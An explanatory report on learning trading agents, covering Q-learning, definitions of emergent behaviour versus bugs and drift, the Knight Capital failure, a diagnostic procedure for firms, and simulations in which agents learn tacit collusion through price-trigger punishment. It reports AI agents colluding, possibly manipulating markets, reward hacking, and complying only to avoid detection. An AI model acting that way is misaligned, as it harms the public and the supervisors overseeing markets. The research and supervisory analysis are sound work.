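# Emergent behaviour in learning trading agents: what counts as emergence, and how supervisors can test for it

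## What is a learning trading agent?

A learning trading agent is a computer program that chooses its own orders in a financial market and changes how it chooses them based on the results. Ordinary trading software follows instructions that people wrote, whereas a learning agent starts with a goal, usually profit, and works out by trial and error which orders serve it. It can therefore settle on a way of trading that nobody programmed, which researchers call emergent behaviour. Some emergent behaviour would be harmless, but some would concern financial supervisors, the public authorities that oversee financial firms or markets. For example, rival programs might stop competing hard with one another, or a program might profit by misleading other traders. Most of the evidence on harmful behaviour comes from simulations in which programs trade against one another in an artificial market.

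### The market

*Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010) reports that more than half of the world's financial markets match buyers with sellers through a limit order book, which is the list of all offers to buy or sell that are still open. The bid is the highest price any buyer offers, the ask is the lowest price any seller will accept, and the bid-ask spread is the gap between them. In one of the paper's examples, the bid is $1.50 and the ask is $1.53, so the spread is three cents. A trader who wants to buy can place a market order and pay $1.53 at once, or place a limit order at $1.51 and wait. The limit order becomes the new bid and narrows the spread to two cents, but a seller may never accept it. Large orders move the price. Someone who sells four units at once into the original book gets $1.50 for the first two, $1.49 for the third and $1.48 for the fourth.

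A market maker is a trader who stands ready both to buy and to sell, and who earns the spread between the buying and selling prices. The market maker risks being left with inventory nobody wants and trading with people who know more.

An informed speculator has better information than others about what an asset is worth and trades to profit from it. A noise trader buys or sells for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, such as a need for cash. In the classic model by the economist Albert Kyle (1985), which Aldridge (2026) summarises in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, the informed speculator hides among the noise traders, and the market maker sees only the total of all their orders and sets the price from that. Heavy buying pushes the price up, so an informed speculator who buys too eagerly reveals the information and pays more for every unit.

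Deciding how hard to trade on what one knows is thus a problem with no obvious answer. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) gave this problem to learning agents in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, one of the main simulation studies in this field.

### Four degrees of learning

Trading programs differ in how much they learn and when. *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, a report by the AFM, the Dutch financial markets supervisor, gives the example of a market maker's program that must decide at which price level to place its next buy order.

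A rule-based algorithm follows rules that people write. For example, it might place an order one cent below the bid, or three cents below after a sharp fall. The same inputs produce the same order until somebody edits the code.

A trained and frozen model learns its rule from data, and the firm stops the training before using the model. In the AFM example, the program sends its order to the fifth-best price level because it has learned that an order there contributed most to profitable runs in the past. Nobody chose that level, but because the model no longer changes, the firm can test exactly the model that will trade.

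Many models become outdated as markets change, so a firm may retrain its model at intervals, say every month, on newer data. Each version stays fixed while it trades, and the firm can test the next one before using it. But a series of small changes can add up to a material one that nobody tested. The EU's markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026), says firms should manage this risk, according to *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, the law firm Linklaters' summary of the briefing.

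An agent that learns online has no separate versions, because it updates its policy, the rule it currently uses to turn observations into actions, while it trades. The program trading on Friday is therefore slightly different from the one the firm tested on Monday. Online learning is the hardest case for a tester, but a frozen model, which no longer learns, also poses a problem because it still trades with whatever strategy it learned in training.

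### Q-learning, one update at a time

The kind of learning at issue is mostly reinforcement learning: learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. It differs from the commoner use of machine learning in trading, where a model studies past examples in order to predict a price and some other piece of software decides what to do about the prediction. A reinforcement-learning agent picks the action itself. (The AFM met no such agent at the high-frequency trading firms it studied in 2022.)

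Q-learning is a simple and old form of it. The agent keeps a table with a row for every situation it can recognise and a column for every action it can take. Each entry is a running estimate of how much reward that action will bring in that situation, counting later rewards as well as the immediate one. After every action the agent revises one entry:

Q(s,a) becomes (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

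Here s is the state, meaning the situation as the agent observes it, and a is the action it took. Q(s,a) is the table entry for that pair, and r is the reward that followed. The next state is s′, and a′ is any action available there, so max Q(s′,a′) is the highest entry in the row for the new state. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now. The learning rate α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the new experience gets against the old estimate. At 0 the agent would learn nothing, and at 1 it would discard its old estimate at every update.

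Suppose α is 0.1, the old entry is 10, the reward is 4, γ is 0.9 and the best entry in the next state is 12. The new experience is worth 4 + 0.9 × 12 = 14.8. The agent adds nine tenths of the old entry to one tenth of 14.8, which gives 9 + 1.48 = 10.48. The new entry is a tenth of the way from 10 to 14.8, and every other entry in the table stays the same.

Each update shrinks the weight of everything before it, so the table has a short memory when α is large. Dou and colleagues call α the forgetting rate for this reason. Half the weight in an entry comes from its last seven updates at α = 0.1, and from its last 69 at α = 0.01, their baseline value. A short memory is a handicap in a noisy market because a few lucky or unlucky trades can determine an entry's value.

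Dou and colleagues chose Q-learning partly because it is transparent and has a clear economic interpretation, and they caution that trading algorithms now in use may not rely on it alone. Results from Q-learning therefore show what a basic learning algorithm can learn to do, but they are weaker evidence about any particular firm's system.

### Exploration

An agent that always took the action with the highest entry could get stuck with a worse action. In the earlier example, if bad luck had brought a reward of −20 instead of 4, the entry would have fallen from 10 to 8.08. If another action in the same row had an entry of 9.5, the agent would then switch to it. The entry of 8.08 may be far too low, but the agent revises only the entries for actions it takes, so the error would remain for as long as the other action's entry was higher.

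The remedy is exploration, which means sometimes taking an action that does not look best. Under the usual scheme, ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy), the agent picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest entry. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, also describes Boltzmann exploration, which tries promising actions more often than less promising ones.

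Designers usually reduce exploration over time. At the start the table's estimates are poor, so the agent loses little by acting at random and learns a lot. Later the estimates are better, and the agent loses more from each random action than it gains by learning from it. On a live market it loses real money. When several agents learn at once, reducing exploration also reduces the noise that each agent's random orders add to the others' data. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a typical schedule, with ε falling from 0.95 to 0.05.

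In Dou and colleagues' simulations, exploration declines far too slowly for any trading desk to use. An agent still explores half the time after a given asset value has come up about 1.4 million times, and by the end it has tried each possible order at random about 1.3 million times on average. Once exploration has faded to nothing, the agent has no regular way to find out that an action it dropped long ago has become a good one.

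### What the designer decides, and what is left to learning

The designer of a learning trading agent specifies its objective, the actions it can take, what it can observe, and the limits on what it may do. The designer also sets the learning rate (α), the discount factor (γ) and the exploration schedule.

In Dou and colleagues' experiments, the agent's objective is trading profit, which is the asset's value minus the price paid, multiplied by the size of the order. The agent chooses among 15 order sizes after observing the last price, the last asset value and the current asset value. With 31 possible prices and 10 possible values, there are 3,100 situations, so the agent's table has 46,500 entries, one for each order size in each situation. The researchers set the starting values with a simple formula, and the agent updates them as it learns. They don't tell the agent how large the noise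 trading is or how the market maker sets prices. They also don't specify how aggressively it should trade on its information or how it should respond to an unexpected price move, so the agent has to learn its trading strategy by updating the table.

Real firms add limits outside the model. *AI in Trading* (2026) lists price collars, which block orders too far from the going price, caps on order size, and limits on the total position. These limits apply to every order the model proposes. The report's publisher, the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), is a private standards body run by market participants. FMSB also objects that much of the worry about AI in markets assumes the AI is fully autonomous, when it is currently usually one module in a larger system under human supervision. This is the industry's own account, drawn from talks with its members, but it is a fair reason not to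 assume that a simulated agent shows how firms trade today.

However, these limits are not enough to detect emergent behaviour. A price collar or size cap applies to one order at a time, and a position limit applies to a running total. Two agents could stay within all of them and still have learned to compete less aggressively with each other.

### When the rivals learn too

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) restates Watkins and Dayan's 1992 result that the table in textbook Q-learning converges to the true values if the agent keeps visiting every pair of state and action indefinitely. The learning rate must also shrink towards zero, which in practice it often does not. More importantly here, the result assumes that the rules of the environment stay the same.

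A market with several learning agents breaks that condition. Suppose an asset is worth $12, and the market maker charges $10 plus ten cents for every unit that traders buy in total. If agents A and B each buy 5 units, the price is $11 and A earns $5. Later, B learns to buy 10. A sees the same situation and again buys 5, but the price is now $11.50 and A earns $2.50. A's table was correct when A learned it, but it is now out of date because B's policy is part of A's environment. A will now adjust, which changes B's environment.

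In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein concludes that studying each algorithm in isolation is not enough. Dou and colleagues use simulations because, they report, no general convergence results exist for a setting like theirs. They run each simulation until no agent's strategy has changed for a million periods in a row, which takes between about 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one decision a second, that is between eight months and nearly 1,600 years. At a thousand decisions a second, it is between six hours and 19 months. The market's basic conditions never change during that time. Goldstein argues that such experiments carry over to real markets better than experiments on people do, since being in a laboratory does not in itself change how an algorithm behaves. This is true of the algorithm, but the simulated market is still a simplified one, and a learning agent's behaviour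 depends on the market as much as on the algorithm.

### Language-model agents and learning lenders

Some newer agents, built on large language models, do not fit the four degrees well. A large language model is a program that produces text, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. A developer turns the model into a trading agent by writing software that sends it instructions and a description of the market, then converts its reply into an order. The weights often stay fixed while the agent trades. The agent adapts because the software also stores notes on earlier trades and adds them to the model's context, the text it receives before it answers. The same model may place a different order if the notes are different.

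Such an agent has frozen weights, but its behaviour may still change as it trades, as an online learner's does. A firm that checked only whether the model had changed would miss this, so it would also have to keep and examine the agent's notes. The objective is also looser, since it is often a sentence in the instructions rather than a formula like a Q-learning agent's. As of February 2026, FMSB did not understand firms to be using generative AI, which includes language models, in direct trading.

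In credit, the counterpart of a learning trading agent is a learning lender, a program that decides who gets a loan, or on what terms, and revises its rule as borrowers repay or default. It does not learn whether the people it turned away would have repaid, just as a trading agent does not learn the results of a type of order it never places.

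## What counts as emergent behaviour, and how does it differ from a bug or drift?

When a learning trading agent starts to trade in a new way, it may have learned a strategy that nobody planned. A programming error or a change in the market can look the same from outside, and each case needs a different remedy. A firm can repair faulty code, for example, but learned behaviour has no faulty line to fix. Telling these cases apart requires a definition of emergence, and several are in use.

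### Weak emergence

In philosophy, emergence usually means that a whole arises from its parts yet seems to behave independently of them. A tornado consists of air and water molecules, for example, but moves as a unit. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) gives a precise version of the idea for systems made of small parts, with a rule for how the parts change from one moment to the next. A large-scale property of such a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule, the starting state and any outside influences, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step.

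Bedau's example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies unless two or three of its neighbours are alive. Some patterns are easy to predict, such as a square block of four living cells, which never changes. But a five-cell pattern called the R pentomino grows irregularly and throws off smaller patterns that travel across the grid. Bedau knew of no way to find out whether the R pentomino grows for ever except to run the game.

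Bedau contrasts weak emergence, which is not mysterious, with strong emergence, in which the whole has causal powers that do not come from its parts. He finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic".

A simulated market has the structure that Bedau's definition describes. The parts are the agents and the market maker, and the rule combines the agents' learning formulas with the way the market maker sets prices. Dou and colleagues had no general theory that could replace their simulations. But a way to derive the results without simulation could exist even if nobody has found it, and Bedau's definition depends on whether one exists. So it is hard to be sure that any given trading pattern is weakly emergent. The definition is also too broad for a supervisor's purposes. For example, simulation may be the only way to derive the exact number of shares that rule-based programs will trade by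 noon, but that number would not worry anyone.

Rushby objects in *On Emergent Misbehavior* that weak emergence merely reflects ignorance, so a property is emergent only until people learn to explain it. His example is traffic jams, which look emergent until someone adds to the model that faster cars cannot overtake in heavy traffic and have to brake. Bedau would answer that the need to simulate is a formal fact, true however much anyone knows. Still, Rushby's objection works against the looser habit of calling any surprise emergent, because what surprises one engineer may not surprise another.

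### Emergent misbehaviour in computer systems

Mogul, in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, uses "emergent behaviour" for what complex systems do that cannot easily be predicted from the behaviour of their components, and calls the unwanted kind "emergent misbehaviour". Rushby notes that most of Mogul's examples involve a loss of performance or fairness, not outright failure. In one example, the routers on a computer network become synchronised.

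Rushby describes two ways in which components that pass all their tests can still misbehave together. First, the engineers may overlook a requirement. They verify properties P, Q and R, but the system fails on a property S that they never thought of, perhaps because S makes sense only for the whole system. Collusion is an example, because it takes more than one program and so cannot show up in a test of one program alone. Second, the engineers may overlook an interaction. Component A works properly with B and with C, but C changes how A and B affect each other. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) gives a standard example from telephones, where separately developed call-forwarding and call-waiting features compete to handle the same call on a busy line.

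Some writers go further and count ordinary faults as emergence. *Types and Forms of Emergence* treats unexpected software faults as an undesirable form of emergence, and *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) puts technical faults in a class called "simple unintentional emergence". Under these definitions, a strange trading pattern could be both a bug and emergent, so it makes no sense to ask which it is. Gore and Reynolds (2007) separate the two in *An exploration-based taxonomy for emergent behavior analysis in simulations*. They argue that emergent behaviour in a simulation needs an explanation so that people can tell valid behaviour from errors in design or coding. Firms and supervisors need to make the same distinction when they decide what to fix.

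### A strategy nobody specified

For trading agents, emergent behaviour is most usefully defined as a stable pattern of action that arises from learning or interaction and that no designer specified. *How to Extend the Abstraction Refinement Model for Systems with Emergent Behavior?* (2022) similarly defines it as behaviour that nobody designed and that may be beneficial, detrimental or neutral. *Autonomics* (2019) suggests monitoring a system for patterns that its specification and test procedures do not list as required, forbidden or allowed. One of its examples is a self-driving vehicle that repeats its path so precisely that it wears out the ground.

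The pattern has to be stable, so an agent's single odd order while exploring does not count. It also has to be unspecified, which is different from unforeseen. Researchers now expect some learning agents to collude in simulations, but the collusion is still emergent because nobody programmed it. Whether behaviour is unspecified is less clear when people select among trained agents. If a firm trains a hundred agents and knowingly keeps the one that manipulates prices, the firm has chosen that conduct without programming it.

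### What one agent learns and what arises between agents

A single agent can learn an unplanned strategy against rivals whose own strategies never change. It might find that placing large orders and then cancelling them moves the price in its favour. This works as long as other traders respond to the orders, whether or not they learn.

Other patterns depend on several agents adjusting to one another. Suppose market makers A and B each choose a spread of two or three ticks, a tick being the smallest price step the market allows. If both choose two, each earns $10,000 a day. If both choose three, each earns $14,000. If they choose differently, the one with the narrower spread wins most of the customers and earns $18,000, while the other earns $4,000. If B's spread is fixed, A always earns more at two ticks, making $10,000 instead of $4,000 when B is at two, and $18,000 instead of $14,000 when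 B is at three. So A would never learn to quote three ticks against a B that didn't react. Three ticks becomes more profitable for A only if B responds to an undercut, for example by going to two ticks from the next day on. A then earns $18,000 once and $10,000 a day after that, and by the third day it has earned less in total than if both had stayed at three.

No agent in such a case has to do anything odd, given its own goals. Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2005), in *Handling emergent resource use oscillations*, describe computer systems with nobody in charge, where "locally reasonable decisions" together produce a collective failure. The agents receive delayed information about how busy a resource is, and its use swings inefficiently up and down.

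The agents don't need to send each other messages either. In *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues distinguish messages from indirect signals, in which one system changes the shared environment and another observes the change, as drivers do when they watch the cars around them. They call such a flow a hidden channel if the sender doesn't know of it and the designers left it out of their model. In a market, prices and quotes can carry this kind of signal. Learning isn't essential, since fixed programs can also interact in unplanned ways. Kopetz and colleagues cite the Flash Crash, the sudden fall in US share prices on 6 May 2010, as a well-known example of emergence.

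### An objective is not a specification

A sceptic might say that an agent told to maximise profit does exactly what its designers asked when it finds a profitable trick. After Knight Capital, an American broker, lost hundreds of millions of dollars through a software error in 2012, the analyst Lawrence Pingree remarked that "Computers do what they're told." *The Financial World of AI* (Davey, 2017) quotes him and also reports the worry of Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, that AI systems will learn to manipulate markets.

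An objective ranks results but does not set out which orders an agent should or should not place in each situation, as a specification of conduct would. With 15 order sizes and 3,100 situations, Dou and colleagues' agent has 15 to the power of 3,100 possible policies, a number with 3,646 digits, and none of these policies appears in the formula for profit. The policy the agent learns also depends on the market, its rivals and chance during exploration.

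The same experiments give direct evidence for this. Hall (2024), an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, summarises the result in the speech *Monsters in the deep?* When there was little noise in the market, agents learned price-trigger strategies, trading cautiously until the price crossed a threshold and then trading aggressively as a punishment. When there was a lot of noise, they learned to be overly cautious instead. The objective was the same in both cases, so the objective alone cannot have specified the conduct.

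The sceptic is right that such an agent has not malfunctioned, and "nobody programmed it" is a poor excuse. Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl warn in *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective* that AI trading may manipulate markets regardless of human intent, and Hall says supervisors will hold the trading manager responsible for harmful behaviour. Hall also suggests training agents on the regulatory rule book, which would add some standards of conduct to their objective. He would then want tests of whether an agent follows the rules for their own sake or merely avoids getting caught.

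### Bugs, drift and badly specified rewards

Software has a bug when it departs from its specification. *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* similarly defines a defect, or bug, as an error in the program, especially one that can lead to a failure. If a program is specified to stop buying at 100 shares but buys 200, that is a bug even if the extra shares make money.

Drift is a change in the data, or in the relation between data and outcomes, that alters a system's results without the system learning a new strategy. Let x be what the agent observes and y what happens after it acts. Data drift is a change in P(x), the probability of each observation. If an agent has always quoted a wider spread on volatile days, its average spread will rise when volatile days become more common. Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), the probability of each outcome given the same observation. For example,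 if more of the people who trade with the agent become well informed, a quote that used to make money can lose money even though the market looks the same.

A learning rival can look like concept drift. In the earlier example of two agents buying the same asset, A's usual order earned less once B had learned to buy more. A's firm would see only the lower profit, but a supervisor who can see both firms' orders would see one agent adapting to another.

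A badly specified reward is a different kind of mistake, because the software does what the designers wrote down, but that isn't what they wanted. Imagine a market maker that makes 1,000 trades a day at a spread of two ticks and 500 at a spread of three. It earns half the spread on each trade, so it makes 1,000 ticks a day at the narrow spread and 750 at the wide one. If the firm rewards total profit, the agent should learn to quote two ticks. If the firm rewards average profit per trade, the agent should learn to quote three, because it then earns 1.5 ticks a trade instead of 1. The firm would make 250 ticks a day less, and its customers would pay more.

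The wide quotes in this example are also emergent, since the designer specified a reward, not wide quotes. The badly specified reward is their cause, and "emergent" describes how they came about. Hall mentions the extreme case, known as reward hacking, in which an AI trained to maximise its score in a computer game circles endlessly to collect bonus points. It also matters whose wishes the reward fails to express. Profit may be what the firm wants, but the public wants a stable and efficient market, so an agent that colludes serves the firm and harms the public.

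One kind of error fits none of these categories neatly. Hall describes how researchers changed a picture of a panda in ways too small for people to see, and a neural network then labelled it a gibbon with very high confidence. He calls this model failure. The code may have run exactly as written, and the network learned no new strategy. Hall asks whether a tiny change in prices could similarly flip a trading model from "buy" to "strong sell". A firm that found no bug or drift would still have to consider this possibility.

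### Knight Capital, a clear case of a bug

Knight's loss is an example of a bug. The facts come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's SMARS program split customers' orders into smaller pieces and sent them to the market. It contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending pieces once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg.

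In July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that ran SMARS. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. When trading opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter no longer worked.

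SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into millions of orders in about 45 minutes. Those millions of orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of stocks it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of others, and it lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 e-mails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

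This failure can be explained without a theory of emergence. SMARS was supposed to stop once an order was filled, and it didn't. Seven servers with the right code handled the same kind of order properly, which comes close to a controlled experiment, and nothing in the SEC's account involves learning. The SEC noted that Knight had no adequate control comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, and that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event.

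### Finding the cause

Most cases are less clear, so a firm needs a procedure. The six steps below are a synthesis, not an established standard. Checking code and changing one thing at a time are ordinary debugging practice, and they fit the definition of a cause in *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* as something without which the effect would not have occurred. Hall recommends testing trading agents in sandboxes with several agents. The order of the steps and the interpretation of their results come from the definitions above rather than from trials on real trading systems.

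Suppose a market maker's agent learns online and may choose any spread of two ticks or more. Over six weeks, its average spread widens from two ticks to three. After using statistics to rule out chance, the firm saves the agent's current policy, logs and software, and investigates using copies. Knight, by contrast, looked for its fault while SMARS was still trading.

The firm begins by checking the code against the specification, including the code that calculates the reward. It should also compare the spreads the agent chose with the ones the software sent to the exchange. If the agent chose a spread of two and the software sent three, there is a bug in the code between them. A bug often produces a sudden jump, but the average spread can rise gradually if the firm installs a faulty release on a few stocks at a time.

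Next, the firm replays old inputs by feeding the market data from before the change, along with the agent's holdings at the time, into the present system. If the system quotes two ticks, as it did then, the inputs have most likely changed. If it quotes three, either the software or the policy has changed. A replay shows what the agent would quote but not how other traders would react, because their actions are already recorded. It can also miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. Hall worries about an agent that has learned to profit by amplifying market shocks and shows no sign of this on a normal day.

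The third step is to freeze learning, so that the agent keeps quoting but no longer updates its policy. If the spread was still slowly widening and the freeze stops it, learning was probably the cause. Freezing doesn't undo what the agent has already learned, so there is no reason to expect the spread to return to two ticks.

The firm can then restore an earlier policy and run it on today's inputs. If the old policy also quotes three ticks, the agent did not need to learn anything new to reach that spread. If it quotes two, its profit is worth measuring, which requires a simulation or a small live trial. Rushing to restore old code can make a problem worse. When Knight tried to fix its problem, it removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, and incoming orders then set off Power Peg on those servers too. A firm should therefore restore a complete, tested version and try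 it away from the market first.

The last two steps need a simulated market. In the first, the firm retrains the agent from the same starting point with different random seeds, the numbers that determine which random actions it tries. If nearly every run ends at three ticks, the reward and the market reliably produce that spread. If only a few do, the original agent may have reached it because of chance results in its early trades. In the second step, the firm replaces the rivals with programs that always quote a competitive two ticks, then lets the agent learn again. If the agent returns to two ticks, the wide spread depended on how the rivals behaved.

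The table shows what each of six possible explanations predicts. The bug is that the software adds a tick to the spread after the agent has chosen it. Under data drift, volatility has risen, and the agent has always quoted wider spreads in volatile markets. Under concept drift, more of the customers are well informed, and the agent has learned to protect itself. The badly specified reward is profit per trade, which the firm introduced six weeks ago. The lone discovery is the agent's finding that many customers trade with this firm whatever its spread.

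| Explanation | Code check | Present system, old inputs | Learning frozen | Earlier policy, today's inputs | Other seeds | Competitive fixed rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug after the agent's choice | Mismatch | 3 ticks | Widens as the faulty release reaches more stocks | 3 ticks | 3 with the faulty code, 2 without | 3 with the faulty code |
| Data drift | No fault | 2 ticks | Follows volatility | 3 ticks | 3 in volatile markets, 2 in calm ones | 3 in volatile markets |
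| Concept drift, then learning | No fault | 3 ticks | Stops widening | 2 ticks, at a loss | 3 with today's customers, 2 with the old ones | 3 ticks |
| Badly specified reward | Code matches the formula | 3 ticks | Stops widening | 2 ticks, with more total profit | 3 in most runs | 3 ticks |
| One agent's discovery | No fault | 3 ticks | Stops widening | 2 ticks, with less profit | 3 in some or most runs | 3 ticks |
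| Pattern between agents | No fault | 3 ticks, or 2 if the agent follows its rivals | Stops, unless the agent follows its rivals | 2 ticks, with more profit until rivals respond | 3 in some or most runs | 2 ticks |

No single step is enough. Suppose the agents have learned to quote three ticks only while their rivals do. The present system will then quote two ticks on old data, from when the rivals quoted two, and the firm might wrongly conclude that the cause is data drift. Running the earlier policy on today's inputs helps to separate the two explanations. Under data drift it would quote three ticks, but here it would probably quote two and undercut the rivals. This test can also fail if the earlier policy already copied its rivals' quotes, in which case the firm has to replace the rivals to find out.

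A badly specified reward and a pattern between agents can also look alike, because in both cases the earlier policy may earn more at first. To tell them apart, the firm can correct the reward and retrain the agent with the same rivals. If the agent returns to two ticks, the reward was at least part of the cause.

Three of the explanations in the table involve emergent behaviour without collusion, and one of those is probably harmless. A market maker that widens its spread because more of its customers are well informed is covering a real cost, and a human trader would do the same.

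Causes can also combine. Suppose a bug in the reward code subtracts every trading fee twice. The agent may then learn to quote a three-tick spread because the reward overstates the cost of each trade. By the table, this would look like a badly specified reward, except that the code check would find a mismatch. Fixing the code would not narrow the spread immediately, because the agent learned its policy from the wrong rewards. If it has stopped exploring, it may never try the narrow spread again. The firm would also have to retrain the agent or restore its earlier policy.

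Drift can start a pattern that the agents then keep going. A volatile month might lead every market maker to widen its spread from two ticks to three, for good reason. If the market calms down and none of them returns to two, the volatility explains why the spreads widened but not why they have stayed wide. The firm could test this by simulating the calm market twice, once with the current agents and once with agents that never went through the volatile month.

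The step with the rivals is the hardest for a firm to do well, because the firm has no access to their programs and must use stand-ins. If the spread returns to two ticks, the firm knows that its agent's behaviour depended on that of its rivals, but not that the agents were colluding. Showing collusion takes further evidence, such as a forced-deviation test, in which the tester runs a simulation, makes one agent depart from its usual action and records how its rivals respond.

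## Can trading agents learn to collude without being told to?

In simulations, trading agents can learn to collude without being told to. Several research teams have put learning agents into an artificial market, told each to maximise its own profit, and found that the agents earned more than they would have by competing. When rivals manage this without agreement or communication, economists call it tacit collusion. Other experiments find no collusion, and researchers disagree about whether the agents have learned to cooperate or have only failed to learn to compete.

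### Sellers that punished price cuts

The work on trading agents grew out of experiments with ordinary products. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let Q-learning programs set the prices of competing goods, with each program updating only its own Q-table. According to the summary in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026), the programs learned to charge more than competitive prices. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival retaliated for a while, which took away the reason to cut, and then both gradually returned to high prices.

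High prices alone would have been weaker evidence of collusion. Waltman and Kaymak showed in 2008 that Q-learning firms restrict their output and earn profits above the competitive level, but Lillo and Macrì (2026) note in *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* that those firms had no explicit way to punish one another.

Calvano and colleagues also used a measure that several later studies have adopted, often called the profit gain:

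profit gain = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

The competitive profit is what each firm earns at the one-round Nash equilibrium, where no firm could do better by changing its own action alone. The cartel profit is what each would earn if they all acted as a single firm. Suppose the observed profit is 142, the competitive profit is 100 and the cartel profit is 160. The profit gain is then (142 − 100)/(160 − 100), or 0.70, so the firms have captured 70% of the extra profit a cartel would earn. Because the index is a share, it doesn't measure how large that extra profit is. With the same competitive profit, a cartel profit of 101 and an observed profit of 100.70 would also give 0.70.

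Calvano and colleagues' market had no random shocks, and every seller had the same information, so it was unclear whether the result would hold in financial markets, where random shocks are common and some traders know more than others.

### Two speculators with the same information

Dou and colleagues built their artificial market to find out. In each period the agents trade a new asset that expires at the end of the period, such as an option on its last day. Two informed speculators, both Q-learning agents, know what the asset is worth. A noise trader places random orders. A group of "information-insensitive" investors, who represent people trading on chart patterns and pension funds that are hedging, buys when the price is below the asset's long-run average value and sells when it is above, whatever the news. The market maker also learns, using a simple method. It estimates from the last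 10,000 periods what the orders reveal about the asset's value, and sets a price that balances the cost of holding inventory against the cost of mispricing.

A small example shows why the speculators would gain from buying less. Suppose the asset is worth $12.40 and the price is $10 plus ten cents for every unit the two speculators buy in total. If each buys 8 units, the price is $11.60 and each earns $6.40. This is the competitive outcome, because neither can do better by changing its own order. If each buys only 6, the price is $11.20 and each earns $7.20, the most they can earn together. But if one buys 8 while the other buys 6, the price is $11.40, and the larger buyer earns $8 while the other earns $6. Each speculator is therefore tempted to buy 8, but if both do, each earns only $6.40.

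The researchers ran each version of the market 1,000 times and varied the amount of noise, measured as the standard deviation of the noise trader's orders. With a noise level of 0.1, the average profit gain was about 0.75. Profits were only about 10% above the competitive level, because even a perfect cartel of two speculators gains little in this kind of market (12.5% in the example above). As the noise increased, the profit gain fell and then rose again, returning to about 0.7 at a noise level of 100.

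This U-shape is odd, since collusion should be harder when rivals are harder to watch. Dou and colleagues explain it by two mechanisms, one at each end of the curve.

### Low noise: price triggers

When noise was low, the agents learned price-trigger strategies, in which a price beyond some threshold sets off aggressive trading as a punishment. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter described such strategies in 1984 for firms that can see the market price but not what their rivals are doing.

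In the example, suppose both speculators are buying 6 units and one considers buying 8, which would gain it 80 cents now. If the price then triggers a period of competition, that speculator earns $6.40 in that period instead of $7.20, a loss of 80 cents. Dou and colleagues' agents value a dollar next period at 95 cents today, so one period of punishment costs 76 cents, slightly less than the gain and so too little to deter. Two periods cost $1.48, which is enough. But if noise hid the extra buying half the time, the expected cost would be only 74 cents, and buying more would be profitable again. This is why price triggers need a market in which the price closely reflects what the speculators did.

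The researchers have three kinds of evidence that the agents used such strategies. In one test, they added an unexpected order from the noise trader. An order equal to 0.25% of a speculator's usual order had no effect on average. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all made the speculators trade more aggressively in the next period, by similar amounts, and slightly more aggressively in the period after that. This pattern fits a threshold, since a smooth reaction would grow with the size of the shock. It also means that the agents punished each other even when none of them had deviated.

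They also tested a forced deviation by making one speculator trade more aggressively for a single period. It earned more in that period and its rival earned less. In the next period, both traded aggressively and earned less than usual.

The most convincing evidence came from hiding the last price from the agents. They could then no longer react to each other, and the profit gain fell to zero.

Dou and colleagues give roughly the following account of how agents that learn a table of numbers can arrive at a punishment strategy. Early in training, both agents act mostly at random, and against a random rival, aggressive orders get higher estimates than cautious ones, whatever the last price was. As they explore less, both agents therefore trade aggressively, which pushes the price far from its usual level. The table entries for this situation settle at low values because the agents are now competing,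 which earns them little profit.

Sometimes both agents happen to place cautious orders, and the price stays moderate. At first they respond to a moderate price with aggressive orders too, which returns them to the extreme price and its low values. Each time, the update lowers the entry for trading aggressively after a moderate price, while the entry for trading cautiously hardly changes because the agents rarely take that action. Eventually the aggressive entry falls below the cautious one, and both agents switch to cautious orders. These keep the price moderate and earn more than competition, so the cautious entry starts to rise.

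The agents end up trading cautiously after a moderate price and aggressively after an extreme one. Neither table represents a rival, a deviation or a punishment.

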